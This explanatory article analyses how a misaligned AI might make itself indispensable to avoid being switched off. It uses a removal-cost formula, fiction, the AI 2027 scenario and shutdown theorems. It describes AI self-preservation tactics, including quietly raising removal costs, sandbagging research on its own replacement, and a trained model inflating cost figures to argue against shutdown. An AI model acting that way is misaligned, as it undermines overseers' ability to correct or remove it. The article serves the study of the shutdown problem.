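# Misaligned AI deliberately making itself indispensable to avoid being switched off

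## What it means for an AI to make itself indispensable

An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers and overseers intended. Such a system might avoid being switched off by making its removal so disruptive that nobody wants to go through with it. It could take on work that an organisation cannot do without, make sure that no other system can easily take over that work, and set things up so that removing it breaks something. People could still switch it off, but they would have good reasons not to. This weakens a common reply to worries about misaligned AI, which is that people can always pull the plug.

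Whether an AI system would ever make itself indispensable on purpose is an open question. A system can also become hard to remove for more ordinary reasons, and distinguishing these cases requires a few terms.

Overseers are the people or bodies with the authority to switch a system off or replace it, and a system can have several at once. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two models made by the AI company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone until the end of the month. The government and the company both acted as overseers, and they disagreed about whether the stop was justified. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) uses the episode to show how unsettled the power to stop an AI system still is. Fable 5 had been public for only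 three days, so few customers can have come to depend on it. The same order would have been much harder to give if the model had been running payrolls and hospital rotas for five years.

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps achieve another goal. Someone who wants to open a bakery has an instrumental reason to save money, and so does someone who wants to sail round the world. The worry about AI is that staying switched on, like having money, helps with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its standard form in 2012, under the name instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that it needs more assumptions than its supporters usually state. An AI system may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, may count against staying on. So a system may have an instrumental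 reason to avoid shutdown without ever acting on it.

### Three ways to end up stuck with a system

Entrenchment is any process that makes a system already in use harder to remove. The word has an older and wider sense in the study of technology, which doesn't require intent. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on the environmental risks of AI, uses it to describe how infrastructure and supply chains become costly to change once they are in place.

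Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to schedule its operating theatres, beds and staff. Three years later the managers want to replace it and find this almost impossible. How did the hospital become so dependent on it?

The system may have become hard to remove simply because it was good at the job. The two people who drew up the rota by hand retired, and the hospital did not replace them. The pharmacy and the blood bank began to plan their days around the system's output. Neighbouring hospitals bought similar systems and treated more patients, so going back to whiteboards was no longer a realistic option. This is emergent dependence, meaning entrenchment that results from usefulness, competition or selection without anyone intending it.

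The vendor may instead have made the scheduler hard to replace by storing the hospital's records in a format that no rival product can read, charging a large fee to export them, and selling the scheduler only in a bundle with other software the hospital needs. This is developer-made lock-in, entrenchment that results from the vendor's commercial choices and not from anything the AI does.

The remaining possibility is that the scheduler itself made the hospital dependent on it. Knowing that the managers review its contract every spring, it writes scheduling rules that only it can interpret, routes the pharmacy's orders through itself unnecessarily, and advises against keeping a paper backup. This is deliberate entrenchment because the scheduler does these things to make its removal less likely. A scheduler that advised against the paper backup only because backups waste nurses' time would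 not be deliberately entrenching itself, even if its advice left the hospital just as dependent on it.

Real cases could mix all three, and they would look much alike from the managers' office, which makes intent hard to establish. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects passages from writers on AI risk that describe both ends of the range. In one, the researcher Dan Hendrycks predicts that power-seeking AI agents "will purposefully manipulate their human overseers" into delegating more decisions to them. Another, from the scenario *AI 2027*, describes users for whom losing a future model would feel like working without a laptop and losing their best friend as well. Hendrycks describes a strategy, while the attachment in *AI 2027* could arise whether or not the model sought it.

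### The shutdown condition

Imagine overseers who suspect that a system is misaligned but are not sure. Let p be the probability that it is misaligned, H the harm it would then do if they left it on, and C the removal cost, meaning everything they lose by switching it off. If they leave the system on, their expected loss is p × H. If they switch it off, they lose C for certain, including in the case where the system was harmless all along. So they should switch it off if

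p × H > C.

Dividing by H restates the rule as a standard of proof, under which overseers switch the system off once p exceeds C / H. If the removal cost C doubles, they need to be twice as confident that something is wrong before they act. If C exceeds H, they do better by this rule to leave the system on, even if they are certain it is misaligned. A system trying to stay on could therefore raise C without tampering with the evidence about its goals.

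H should include only harm that a shutdown would still prevent. In one of Perez's scenarios, a misaligned agent diverts electricity to its own computing, which takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. After the agent is halted, the plants take days to regain capacity, and the population has no backup supply in the meantime. The water already lost should not count for or against the shutdown.

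The rule is also a simplification. Overseers may have options between on and off, such as taking away some of a system's permissions, and many people would accept a loss greater than p × H to avoid a small chance of a very large disaster. People also don't reliably act as such a rule prescribes. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez, who recounts the case, also cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although they are supposed to break off and go around. Pressing the escalator button would have had almost no downside, so a high removal cost is only one possible explanation when people leave a dangerous machine running.

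### What removal costs

The removal cost breaks down into three parts:

C = v × T + M + D.

Here v is the value lost per day without the system, T is the number of days until a substitute works, M is the cost of migration, and D is the damage that the removal itself causes.

For the hospital, v is the daily loss from using the best available stopgap, presumably clerks with spreadsheets, instead of the scheduler. That loss includes cancelled operations, idle surgeons and patients waiting on trolleys. T is how long it lasts. M covers the one-off work of moving to a replacement, such as exporting records, reconnecting other departments and retraining staff. D, unlike the daily loss, remains even if a substitute is ready the same afternoon. For example, if the pharmacy's ordering software crashes when the scheduler stops responding, and patients miss doses that night, the missed doses belong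 to D.

Each part of the strategy described at the start raises different terms in this sum. Embedding a system in critical work raises v, making it hard to replace raises T and M, and tying its removal to damage raises D. Because v and T are multiplied, an increase in either makes the other matter more. A vital system with a ready replacement can be removed with little loss, and so can a trivial system that nobody could rebuild.

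T depends on substitutability, which is how quickly and cheaply another system can take over the same work. People can also be the substitute if they still know how to do the job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided fell by about 6% after some months of working with AI. The decline was modest and the period short, but it shows that people can lose the skills needed to take over from an AI without anyone intending it.

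Industrial plants are the clearest examples of D. Perez explains that nobody can just switch off a chemical plant, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, and a sudden halt can release all of them. Trained operators have to shut the plant down in a set order. Even when a US court halts an operation because it is an imminent danger, workplace law requires the shutdown to proceed "in a safe and orderly manner". The danger of a sudden halt comes from the chemistry, whether or not anyone wanted the plant to be hard to stop, so a large D alone is poor evidence that someone made a system hard to stop on purpose.

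C also depends on who calculates it. Oly Sourbut's essay *Can’t we just unplug it?* asks who the "we" in the title is, since everyone who benefits from a system has some incentive to oppose its removal. A patient who needs an operation next week, a manager worried about the budget and the developer would each put a different figure on v. *Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI, points out that companies are reluctant to turn off their revenue streams. If the developer holds the switch, its lost sales count in the calculation even when the rest of the world would hardly miss the product.

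Finally, overseers act on what they believe C to be, and a system that advises them can change that belief without changing anything else. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a small language model to do this, as a test case for a method of detecting hidden behaviour. They trained it to argue against plans to shut down or replace an AI system, whether itself or some other tool, when its instructions implied that no one was reviewing its answers. Most of the kinds of objection they list fit a term of the formula. Warnings about transition risk concern M and D. The loss of institutional memory lengthens T and adds to M. A substitute that performs worse keeps v from falling to zero. Sunk cost fits no term, because the money is gone whether or not the system stays, so an argument from sunk cost can only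 mislead.

A training example from Kane and colleagues shows how ordinary this behaviour can look. A vice-president at a software company has decided to cancel an AI documentation tool that costs $95,000 a year and wants help announcing it. The misaligned AI rewrites the announcement as an open question and argues that, without the tool, engineers would spend 8 to 12 hours a week writing documentation, at a cost of about $180,000 a year. Its weekly figures imply that an engineer's time costs $400 an hour. At $150 an hour, the same work would cost roughly $78,000 a year, less than the tool, so the argument for keeping it would fail. Kane and colleagues trained this behaviour in, so the example is not evidence that language models do it unprompted. But the tactic requires no special access or technical skill, and it could work on a manager who doesn't check the hourly rate.

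### Other ways a system can be hard to unplug

Sourbut wrote the essay after officials at the British foreign ministry asked whether people could just unplug AI if it became too dangerous. The essay describes six properties that make a system hard to unplug, most of them familiar from things other than AI.

| Property | What gets in the way | Examples from Sourbut |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | Flash floods, pandemics |
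| Imperceptibility | People do not notice its power, or its harmful ends, in time | Coups that rely on treachery, hidden reservoirs of disease |
| Robustness | It has no single point of failure | The internet, decentralised insurgencies |
| Dependence | Other things of value rest on it and would suffer without it | Large banks, energy production, telecoms |
| Defence | It can strike back at those who try, or deter them from trying | Militaries, large companies, dangerous animals |
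| Expansionism | It copies itself, spreads or grows | Computer viruses, invasive species |

Rapidity and imperceptibility prevent overseers from becoming suspicious until it is too late, because their estimate of p in the shutdown condition stays too low. With robustness and expansionism, the overseers do decide to stop the system, but it keeps running. With dependence, they may know exactly what they are dealing with and have a working off switch, but they decline to use it because C is too high.

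Defence and dependence overlap when an AI makes a credible threat of damage if it is removed. Such a threat is a deterrent, which Sourbut counts as a form of defence, and it also contributes to D in the formula.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how an organisation that depends on an AI system may keep its legal authority over the system and its physical access to the machines, but find it harder every year to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable, since independent fallback systems, staff who still have the expertise and rehearsed transitions all make intervention easier. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to AI, likewise lists an AI system's high value, and the dependency this creates,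 among the factors that can undermine a human controller's rules for when to intervene.

In Thorstad's version of the usual technical account, the shutdown problem is to design agents that shut down when asked, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. An AI that had deliberately made itself indispensable could meet the first condition by shutting down whenever asked, but it would violate the second because it had worked to keep people from asking. Testing whether it shuts down on request would therefore not reveal the problem.

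An AI that makes itself indispensable is also a borderline case of what people mean by losing control of AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the safety report's definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Robustness and expansionism could make regaining control impossible, while dependence could make it extremely costly. There is no sharp line at which switching off the AI becomes so costly that people are no longer free to do it.

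Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble sooner than the other properties, and thought it could arise without a scheming AI. Developers competing for market share already have an incentive to build systems that people rely on, but much less reason to build systems that hide or copy themselves. In a comment on *Un-unpluggability*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that people would first come to depend on narrow AI systems, economically and emotionally, and that a more general AI would later emerge among those systems and inherit their position. The reader thought this far more likely than an AI first appearing and then contriving to make humanity dependent on it. Sourbut found this plausible without ruling out the alternatives. A capable system might aim to make people dependent on it, and people can also create that dependence by accident or by choice.

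## Where the idea came from

The worry that people might become unable to give up their machines is more than 160 years old. In its early versions, the machines have no desires, and people become dependent on them through their own choices. The idea that a machine might use this dependence to protect itself came later, first in fiction and then in research.

### Machines that want nothing

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. Charles Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years earlier, and Butler applied its theory of natural selection to machines. He suggested that machines are selected for their usefulness to people, who build more of the ones that serve them well and let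 the others die out. Butler expected machines to keep improving much faster than living things, until humans were to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

Butler gives these future machines no aims of their own. "Ambition will never torture them", he writes, and he expects them to treat people kindly because they will need people to feed and repair them. He still calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, because more people become bound to them each day. He answers the objection that this is impossible by saying that "the mischief is already done". In terms of the shutdown condition, this means the removal cost C is already too high for anyone to accept, although no machine has done anything to raise it.

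Butler recalled some thirty years later that this letter was the first part he wrote of *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel about a country that has destroyed its modern machinery. The novel includes long extracts from the treatise that persuaded the country to destroy it. The treatise's fictional author fears how quickly machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants to stop them while people still can.

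*The Machines*, the closing chapter of Butler's treatise, also explains why giving up a machine can do more harm than the machine ever did good. Steam power has allowed the population to grow, so suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the population overnight without any more food, rather than a return to life before steam. The hospital in the previous section could not go back to whiteboards for much the same reason. Since the harm grows with time, *The Machines* argues for accepting a great deal of suffering at once. It proposes destroying all the improvements of the last 300 years, though its author says he would have preferred 500.

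Butler also noticed that people may not use a working off switch. The treatise concedes that a train driver can stop the engine whenever he pleases, but says he chooses to stop it only where his employers want, because they provide his food and warmth. Hardly any driver has ever stopped an engine on a whim, though the engine does nothing to prevent it.

The treatise argues that nothing has a will of its own, whether steam engine or person, since outside forces determine what people do. It also describes a potato in a dark cellar, which sends its shoots along the floor and up the wall towards the window as though it knew what it wanted. If that counts as having a purpose, a machine could have one without being conscious. But even by this broad definition, the steam engine does nothing to keep people dependent on it.

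A second Erewhonian writer answers the treatise by arguing that machines are extra limbs. The writer describes a spade as an extension of the forearm and a train as a foot that 500 people can own at once. On this view, depending on a machine is no more alarming than depending on a leg. The comparison works for spades and trains but would fail for a machine whose goals differed from its owner's.

In E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground in separate cells and depend on a worldwide Machine for air, food, light and conversation. Kuno, a young man who has climbed to the surface and back, tells his mother that people built the Machine to do their will but "cannot make it do our will now". He talks as if it had aims of its own and says it would let people die if it could work without them. The narrator gives a more ordinary explanation, that people went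 too far in pursuing comfort. A Central Committee announces each new step, but it is yielding to pressure that nobody can trace.

Forster describes how the alternatives disappear. The authorities abolish respirators, which people need to breathe on the surface, and only a few lecturers complain. Knowledge of the Machine becomes so divided that no one understands the whole. Both changes lengthen T, the time until a substitute works, in the formula for the removal cost, and by the end there is no substitute. Then the part of the Machine that repairs the rest breaks down. People complain about the spoiled music and the stinking bathwater but get used to both, and they die in their thousands when the Machine stops.

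Nobody in the story tries to switch the Machine off. It fails by accident, and people suffer the harm that switching it off would have caused. Extreme dependence is therefore dangerous even when the system is harmless and everyone wants to keep it.

### Asimov gives the machine a reason

Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict", first published in 1950, portrays machines that act deliberately. According to a plot summary by COVE, an educational website, superintelligent computers called the Machines run the world economy in 2052 and have ended war and unemployment. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices small economic errors. Some people have lost their jobs because the Machines supplied wrong information. Byerley finds links to the Society for Humanity, a group opposed to the Machines, and suspects it of sabotage. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes instead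 that the Machines are making the errors on purpose, to move members of the Society out of positions from which they could do harm.

Calvin's explanation depends on Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which Deseret News sets out in a March 2026 retelling of the story. A robot must not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other laws. The Machines apply the first law to humanity as a whole. Because humanity now depends on the Machines, damaging them would harm humanity, so the first law requires them to protect themselves, even though self-protection normally ranks last. By the same reasoning, the Machines could refuse an order to shut down, because obedience ranks below preventing harm.

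Asimov's Machines are an early example of machines that deliberately protect themselves because people need them. They ruin a few careers so quietly that the head of the world government blames the Machines' opponents. Better-known machines in fiction use force. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL kills crew members who plan to deactivate it, and in the *Terminator* films, the defence system Skynet starts a nuclear war when its operators try to shut it down.

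The story only partly anticipates deliberate entrenchment. The Machines protect themselves because they are already indispensable, and they do it by weakening the people who might remove them. They did not trick anyone into handing over the economy, and they don't make themselves harder to replace. They also mean well, though Calvin thinks the outcome is wonderful and Byerley thinks it is horrible. If Calvin has read the Machines correctly, a system without selfish goals could still resist removal because it believed, perhaps rightly, that people would suffer without it.

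### Wiener's warning about purposes

Ten years later, Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) brought the question into a scientific journal, *Science*. Wiener was a mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He thought people had dismissed Butler too easily by assuming that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in. His counterexample was a program that played draughts and learned from its past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

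People give Wiener's machines their purposes, and may give them the wrong ones. He imagines a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum production. The factory fills with bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory works faster than its owner can follow, but it isn't trying to keep itself running. With such machines, Wiener writes, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compares people in this position to patients with sound muscles who cannot stand because they get no information about the position of their limbs. The difficulty is recognising the harm in time, not coping without the machine.

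Wiener comes closer to describing entrenchment when he discusses slavery. Slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and obedient, and he doubted that anyone could fully have both. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master. He expected increasingly capable machines to gain the same kind of hold over people. But he did not suggest that a machine would seek this hold or have any reason to mind being switched off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro took that step in 2008, four years before Bostrom, with his argument for instrumental convergence.

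### Usefulness as a route to influence

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, combined the idea that people could come to depend on AI with the idea that AI could act deliberately. Christiano doubted the familiar picture of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. The essay describes two slower kinds of failure, both of which start with people using AI across the economy.

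In the first part, people get what they can measure. Trial and error makes AI very good at goals with quick, measurable results, such as persuading someone or reducing the number of reported crimes. It helps much less with finding out what is true or preventing crime, because those are harder to measure. As people hand more of society over to AI, the figures keep improving while the things they are supposed to measure may not, and people gradually lose the ability to check for themselves. They could opt out, but only by giving up modern technology more completely than the Amish do, and few would consider it. The AI systems in this part pursue goals, but becoming hard to remove isn't one of them, so this is emergent dependence, much as Butler and Forster described it.

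The second part introduces systems that seek influence. Training an AI involves searching through a huge number of possible systems and keeping those that perform well. Developers can see the performance but not the goals that produce it. Some of the systems that perform well may seek influence, since good performance is a way to get it. Christiano argues that these systems at first gain influence mainly by being useful and looking harmless. They make money for their owners and give sensible policy advice so that people will consult them more often.

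Butler had already described a selection process that favours useful machines. Christiano added that the same process could favour machines that have their own reason to be useful.

The rest of the second part explains how this could end badly. Now and then a system misbehaves openly. For example, an automated company might run off with the money, or a law enforcement system might seize resources and resist being shut down. People deal with these small failures and keep automating, until society could no longer recover from many systems failing at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack sets off a chain of failures. At that point, influence-seeking systems have more to gain by taking control than by continuing to cooperate, and people discover they can't get rid of them.

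Most of the dependence in this story still comes from people, who automate because it is profitable. The systems take advantage of it, and some encourage it by seeking to be consulted more. They seek influence in general, and being hard to remove is only one of its benefits. The essay also assumes that AI has time to spread widely. If progress were very fast, Christiano expected similar problems to arise inside a single AI laboratory, before the rest of society had much chance to become dependent on the system. The essay is a forecast told as a story, without experiments to support it, and Christiano remarks that none of its concerns are new.

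By 2023 governments were considering the same two possibilities. Before that year's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published a discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. It described people handing important decisions to AI under commercial and geopolitical pressure and, separately, AI systems that seek to increase their own influence. It noted that experts disagree about the second possibility.

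### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, describes an AI that protects itself partly by preventing its own replacement. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month. In September 2027 OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain trained Agent-4 by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, and for honesty only where someone could check. As a result, it has the goals of continuing to do research, gaining influence and avoiding being shut down.

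Individual copies don't mind being switched off, because it happens to them all the time, but the group tries to preserve itself for much the same reasons that human organisations do. It deliberately underperforms on research that would lead to its replacement, and on the small share of safety research that might expose it. This keeps T high, because OpenBrain has to wait longer for a substitute. The group works well on everything else, since people would notice and retrain it if it stopped being useful.

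OpenBrain's safety researchers then find inconclusive signs that Agent-4 is working against the company. They want to suspend it and go back to the previous model, Agent-3. By then, Agent-4 controls much of OpenBrain's daily work and handles its cybersecurity, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In one of the scenario's two endings, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

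The committee's main concern about removing Agent-4 is that America could lose its lead over China, a risk Agent-4 did not create. Even in a scenario about a scheming AI, much of the pressure to leave it running comes from competition between people.

Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 might be able to seize power by force in December 2027, but it knows people could probably still "pull the plug" if they tried. It chooses instead to work through ordinary politics and make itself valuable enough that they won't want to. It gives excellent advice, trades favours and plays down arguments for actions that would go against its interests. Senior officials talk to it for hours a day and soon find the thought of losing it unbearable.

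Still, an AI that can choose its successor has less need to make itself hard to replace. Agent-4's main protection is that it has designed its successor to serve its interests, so it loses little when OpenBrain replaces it. The same thing happens in 2029, when the United States ceremoniously replaces Agent-5 with a model developed jointly with China, and that model inherits its predecessors' distorted values.

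*AI 2027* has had several corrections, all about timing. In July 2025 its authors pushed back their median forecast for an AI that can do all of a top engineer's coding by about a year and a half. That November they added that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level general AI, and that their medians had been somewhat later. Lifland's median for the coding milestone, for example, had been 2030. These changes don't affect the account of why Agent-4 would protect itself, which depends on the goals training produces and what those goals give a system reason to do.

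## The case that a misaligned AI would entrench itself on purpose

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 protects itself because training gave it goals that it could not pursue while switched off. That is a story about one system at one company. The general argument, that many kinds of misaligned system would have a reason to make themselves costly to remove, has five premises:

1. The system has goals that outlast its present task.
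2. Those goals conflict with the goals of its overseers.
3. It can pursue them only while it is running.
4. Its overseers may switch it off.
5. It can raise the removal cost, and doing so is safer for it than resisting openly.

If all five premises hold, the system has an instrumental reason to entrench itself and will do so unless another of its goals outweighs that reason. The argument does not establish whether any real system meets the premises.

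The argument requires only that an AI act as if it wanted things, as a chess program acts as if it wanted checkmate. The AI doesn't need to have feelings. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, suggests that anyone who objects to talk of machines wanting things can read it as shorthand.

### A chess robot and its plug

Most of the premises go back to a thought experiment. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk from March 2008, asked what a robot would do if it cared only about playing chess. The robot can't play any more games once someone turns it off, so any action that lets this happen is very bad by its own standards. It will therefore try to prevent being turned off, even if its designers never gave it a fear of death.

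Omohundro thought this would be true for any goal and any internal design, as long as the system chose the actions most likely to achieve its goal. He also explained why a powerful AI might become so single-minded. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money without ending up better off. An AI that could inspect and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. It would end up behaving as though it scored every outcome and tried to get the highest expected score.

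Omohundro's later piece, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), extends the robot example. If the robot believes the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, because its scoring does not penalize murder.

Bostrom's 2012 definition of instrumental convergence, quoted in Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), builds on the same idea: some means would raise the chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* then made instrumental convergence central to the case that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

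The argument fails if any of the first four premises is false. A robot that wants only to win the current game has no reason to avoid being unplugged afterwards. An AI whose goals matched its overseers' would usually agree with them about when it should stop. An AI that could pass its goals to a successor, as Agent-4 does, would lose little by shutting down. And an AI can't guard an off switch it doesn't know about. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI from DeepMind, which shuts down whenever people want it to because it doesn't know they can shut it down and has no way to stop them.

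The fifth premise is an addition to Omohundro's talk, in which the robot resists openly, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and steals resources. Open resistance might be a poor strategy under the shutdown condition, which says that overseers switch a system off if p × H exceeds C. If a robot fights the roboticist, the overseers' estimate of p jumps to almost 1, and they will leave it running only if C is greater than H or they can't switch it off. A system that quietly becomes necessary barely changes their estimate of p, and it needs to raise C only enough to make them hesitate.

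This works only if the AI does it quietly. An AI that threatened to cause damage if it were removed would raise C, but it would also reveal that it was misaligned.

### From 1% to 20%

Suppose an AI schedules freight for a country's ports and will eventually cause $100 billion of harm if it is misaligned. The invented figures below show the cost of removing it before and after two years of entrenchment.

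| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value lost per day without it (v) | $50 million | $100 million |
| Days until a substitute works (T) | 10 | 120 |
| Lost value in total (v × T) | $0.5 billion | $12 billion |
| Cost of migration (M) | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Damage from the removal itself (D) | $0 | $5 billion |
| Removal cost (C) | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Overseers act if p is above | 1% | 20% |

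If the overseers think there is a 10% chance that the system is misaligned and would cause a $100 billion disaster, their expected loss from leaving it on is $10 billion. Before entrenchment, switching it off would cost $1 billion, so they would do it. Afterwards, it would cost $20 billion, so they would leave the system on even though they are just as suspicious of it. The system would survive without hiding any evidence, and removing it would still cost far less than the disaster.

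The change in the evidence the overseers need is even larger. Suppose they initially put the chance of misalignment at 0.5%. To reach 1%, they need a warning sign about twice as likely to come from a misaligned system as from a safe one. To reach 20%, they need one about 50 times as likely. A single odd log entry might be enough to reach 1%, but reaching 20% probably requires something close to catching the system in the act.

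Most of the increase comes from v and T together. Doubling v alone would add $0.5 billion to the removal cost, and lengthening T alone would add $5.5 billion, but doing both adds $11.5 billion. A system that wanted to protect itself would therefore gain most by taking on more important work and making sure nobody else could do it. Overseers could reduce C from $20 billion to $9 billion by keeping a substitute that could take over in 10 days, even if nothing else changed.

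The strategy can also backfire. If the overseers notice the AI discarding documentation or blocking a rival system, and their estimate of p rises to 25%, the expected harm is $25 billion and they should switch it off despite the higher cost. Entrenchment protects a misaligned AI only if it raises C by enough to outweigh any suspicion it creates, so the AI benefits most from steps that look like good service.

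### When the harm is extinction

The calculation changes if H is human extinction. Suppose overseers value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million and ignore future generations. H is then $80 quadrillion, so if removing the system costs $20 billion, they should switch it off if p is above one in four million. Even a removal cost of $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output, would raise the threshold only to one in 800. The AI therefore can't make itself valuable enough to justify a serious risk of extinction, unless removing it would itself kill people on that scale, as the failure of Forster's Machine does.

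Entrenchment could then work only through doubt about p or disagreement over who pays.

Nobody can measure a probability of one in four million. Following the rule literally would mean switching off almost any powerful AI, and few overseers would do that. They are more likely to treat a very small probability as zero, which leaves only C in the calculation. A high removal cost also gives them a motive to round down, since someone who would lose a business by switching the system off would rather believe the warnings are far-fetched.

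The people who would pay to remove the system may also be a small fraction of those it endangers. Extinction would harm everyone, but a company that switches off its best product bears much of the cost itself. If the company is worth $100 billion and considers only its own balance sheet, the most it can lose is $100 billion, so its threshold for acting is 20%, as in the freight example. Governments can reason similarly. The committee in *AI 2027* keeps Agent-4 running because stopping would put America at a disadvantage while China carried on. If a rival's AI would cause the same disaster anyway, switching off one's own prevents less harm, which also lowers H.

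### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to state the chess robot argument mathematically. The best-known result is from Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, and Thorstad explains it clearly. Turner's team uses a Markov decision process, a simplified world with states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the optimal policy earns the most reward over time.

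We can study which actions are optimal without knowing what the rewards are. Imagine an agent that can end up in one of four states. In one, it is switched off for good. It can reach the other three only by staying on, and it can remain in whichever it prefers. If we assign four different rewards to the states at random, a very patient agent will head for the largest. That reward is in the off state in a quarter of the arrangements, so the agent avoids shutdown in the other three quarters. It does so because staying on lets it reach more states, not because it values being on for its own sake.

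Turner and colleagues prove a general result about actions that keep more futures open. Suppose the possible futures after action A include a relabelled copy of every future that action B leads to, and the agent can reach A's futures only by taking A. Then, however much the agent discounts later rewards, A is optimal under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as B. Being switched off leaves only one future, so avoiding it tends to be optimal.

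The theorem supports the premise that a system can pursue most goals only while it is running, but it doesn't establish the rest of the argument. Counting arrangements of rewards shows how many possible goals favour staying on, but not which goals developers are likely to produce. The theorem also describes perfect policies, which training doesn't produce. In its model, shutdown is a state the agent can choose not to enter, whereas in reality overseers decide whether to shut a system down. The model has no overseers, so the theorem can't show that an agent would try to influence them.

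Thornley's theorems concern an agent whose overseers have a shutdown button. At a given moment, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get them to press it. These actions change only the chance that someone presses it. Thornley assumes that the agent has consistent preferences, thinks at least one step ahead, and doesn't care about interfering with the button in itself. Under these conditions, the agent will reliably try to stop people from pressing the button if it prefers to stay on, and try to get them to press it if it prefers to be off. The result therefore doesn't show that AI systems will prefer to stay on.

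To show why an agent would often care how long it runs, Thornley imagines one whose job is to discover facts. It may have a short life or a long one, and in either case it discovers between 0 and 5 facts and always prefers more to fewer. That gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent can rank any two outcomes or treat them as exactly equal, it can be indifferent about at most six of these pairs. For example, if it considers a short life with 3 facts exactly as good as a long life with 2, it must prefer that short life to a long one with 1 fact. It therefore prefers one life to the other in at least 30 pairs, so it will often have a reason to interfere with the shutdown button.

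A further theorem concerns how much the agent will sacrifice to prevent shutdown. A useful fact-finding agent should be patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts later. If it would otherwise be shut down before the later step, and shutting down earns it no facts, it will also give up those 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more. Entrenchment involves the same trade, because the system spends effort now to become less likely to be removed later. Patience also helps make an agent useful for long projects, so developers can't remove it without losing some of that usefulness.

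Thornley examines whether developers could avoid the problem by building an agent that violates one of these assumptions. They could train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, but they might only teach it to avoid the methods they thought of. Thornley lists other methods, including misleading arguments, promises, threats and a decoy button. It would be especially hard to train an agent not to make itself indispensable, because developers reward systems for being useful. Thornley finds it more promising to train agents that have no preference between shorter and longer lives. Such an agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 if both lives were the same length, but an extra fact would not make it prefer the longer life.

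### When fighting beats complying

Neither result compares entrenchment with open resistance. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) comes closer by modelling when an AI would do better to seize control than to keep obeying. The AI earns a reward r at every step while it runs, and people shut it down with probability q at each step. Fighting them brings the AI a one-time loss F. Its patience, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. With a γ of 0.99, a reward one step later is worth 99% as much.

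If the AI complies forever, its expected reward is r / (1 − γ(1 − q)). If it fights at once, it loses that step's reward and a further F, but can never be switched off afterwards, so its expected reward is γr / (1 − γ) − F. It should fight if the second amount is larger.

For an AI with a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, complying is worth about 50 steps of reward and winning a fight without any losses is worth 99. It will fight if doing so loses it less than about 49 steps of reward. An AI with a γ of 0.5 cares too little about the future to fight, even if the chance of shutdown were 50% per step and fighting lost it no reward.

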